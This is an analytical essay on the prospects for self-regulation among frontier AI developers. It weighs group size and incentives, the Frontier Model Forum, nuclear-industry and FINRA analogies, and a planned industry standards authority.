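Frontier AI meets one of the conditions for self-regulation better than most industries because it has so few leading firms. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, by Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni, supports the idea that having few firms helps. It models when AI developers would follow ethical guidelines that nobody enforces. Actors in the model tend to copy others who are doing better, with some randomness. Cooperating requires a sacrifice but prevents a shared loss if enough actors take part. Cooperation does best in small groups, when the sacrifice is small and when the actors think failure is likely to be disastrous.

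Suppose a disaster will cost each member of a group 100 unless at least half of them contribute to preventing it. If each other member has a 50% chance of contributing, a member's contribution decides the outcome 38% of the time in a group of four, 18% in a group of 20 and 8% in a group of 100.

| Group size | Value of contributing if failure brings disaster 90% of the time | Value if it brings disaster 50% of the time |
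|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34 | 19 |
| 20 | 16 | 9 |
| 100 | 7 | 4 |

If contributing costs 10, it is worthwhile in groups of four and 20 when the risk is higher, but only in the group of four when the risk is lower. If it costs 40, it isn't worthwhile in any of these cases. These results suggest starting by having a few leaders make commitments that require little sacrifice, which is roughly what the Forum has done. They also suggest that sharing information about flaws won't necessarily lead to an agreement to slow down, which requires a much larger sacrifice.

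The other conditions are less favourable. An official in Törbel could count cows, but developers can hide a training run or an unreleased model from one another. The benefits of restraint are also hard to see. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes an Australian lobster fishery where crews that fish less leave more lobsters to breed and can catch lobsters more easily later. A developer that slows down may prevent a disaster, but nobody can be sure that it did.

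Fast change gives developers less time to learn which rules work. Törbel's limit on cows lasted for centuries, and families expected their grandchildren to need the same pasture. The Forum took about 20 months from its launch to get its first agreement signed, several times as long as open-weight models now take to match the capabilities of leading closed ones. Its members can't assume they will all still be at the frontier in five years, so a good reputation with the others may be worth little to them.

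Nuclear companies also had less to lose from sharing safety lessons than AI developers do. In the 1980s most were electric utilities with local monopolies, so a utility in Ohio could teach one in Georgia how to avoid accidents without losing customers to it. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and sharing a safety technique can reveal to rivals how a developer's model works.

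Foreign developers also make Ostrom's principles harder to apply, since her main cases were each within one country. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro almost certainly qualified when it came out, because it matched an Anthropic model that was only 64 days old. No Chinese company belongs to the Forum, but a disaster involving a Chinese model could still turn the American public against AI.

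*From Firms to Computation* treats Ostrom's principles as ways of changing which behaviour succeeds. Members of a group who cheat tend to do better than those who cooperate, but a group of cooperators can do better than a group of cheats. Good rules reduce the advantage of cheating. In AI, however, competition between groups may reward the wrong kind of cooperation. If American and Chinese developers see each other as rival groups, those on each side have a reason to work together to develop AI faster.

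### What advocates and critics conclude

King, whose research found little benefit from the early Responsible Care program, still thinks self-regulation has to be part of the solution to global problems. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* quotes him saying "Firms can regulate where nations cannot", since they operate across borders and some have more money than governments. This argument is somewhat persuasive for AI, because an American company can apply the same safety rules in every country where it works, but less so for developers that don't want to join.

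Trout thinks AI developers could set up something like INPO before a disaster instead of after one, but says the Forum still has "a very long way to go". Trout's proposed insurance mandate would push developers into a common body.

Karpf expects any such monitoring to fail without government force. Amodei compared the evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. He also doubts that evaluators will stay independent, because people who have a desk at Anthropic and earn a fifth of their neighbors' pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

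The nuclear case gives both sides some support. Peer review found problems and raised standards, as advocates hope, but at Peach Bottom only a shutdown by the regulator got results. Trout and Karpf both want the state involved, and differ mainly over how much of the work companies can do under its supervision.

A new body may soon test these arguments. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies plan to launch the authority by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. That would fill some of the gaps in the Forum's monitoring, but the companies have not said how the authority would enforce its standards.

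The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the body American brokerage firms run to regulate themselves. But the law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel members, and a federal agency oversees its rules. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, and the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator in July, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported.

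That plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to face the first round of assessments, although they could later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the authority will become a barrier to new competitors, especially open-model developers, who may have little say in its standards.

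If no law backs the authority, its power will depend on what a developer loses by leaving. If insurers, large customers and government purchasers all required its certificate, losing it could cost a developer billions of dollars in sales. If none of them did, a developer could leave as soon as a standard threatened to delay its next model.
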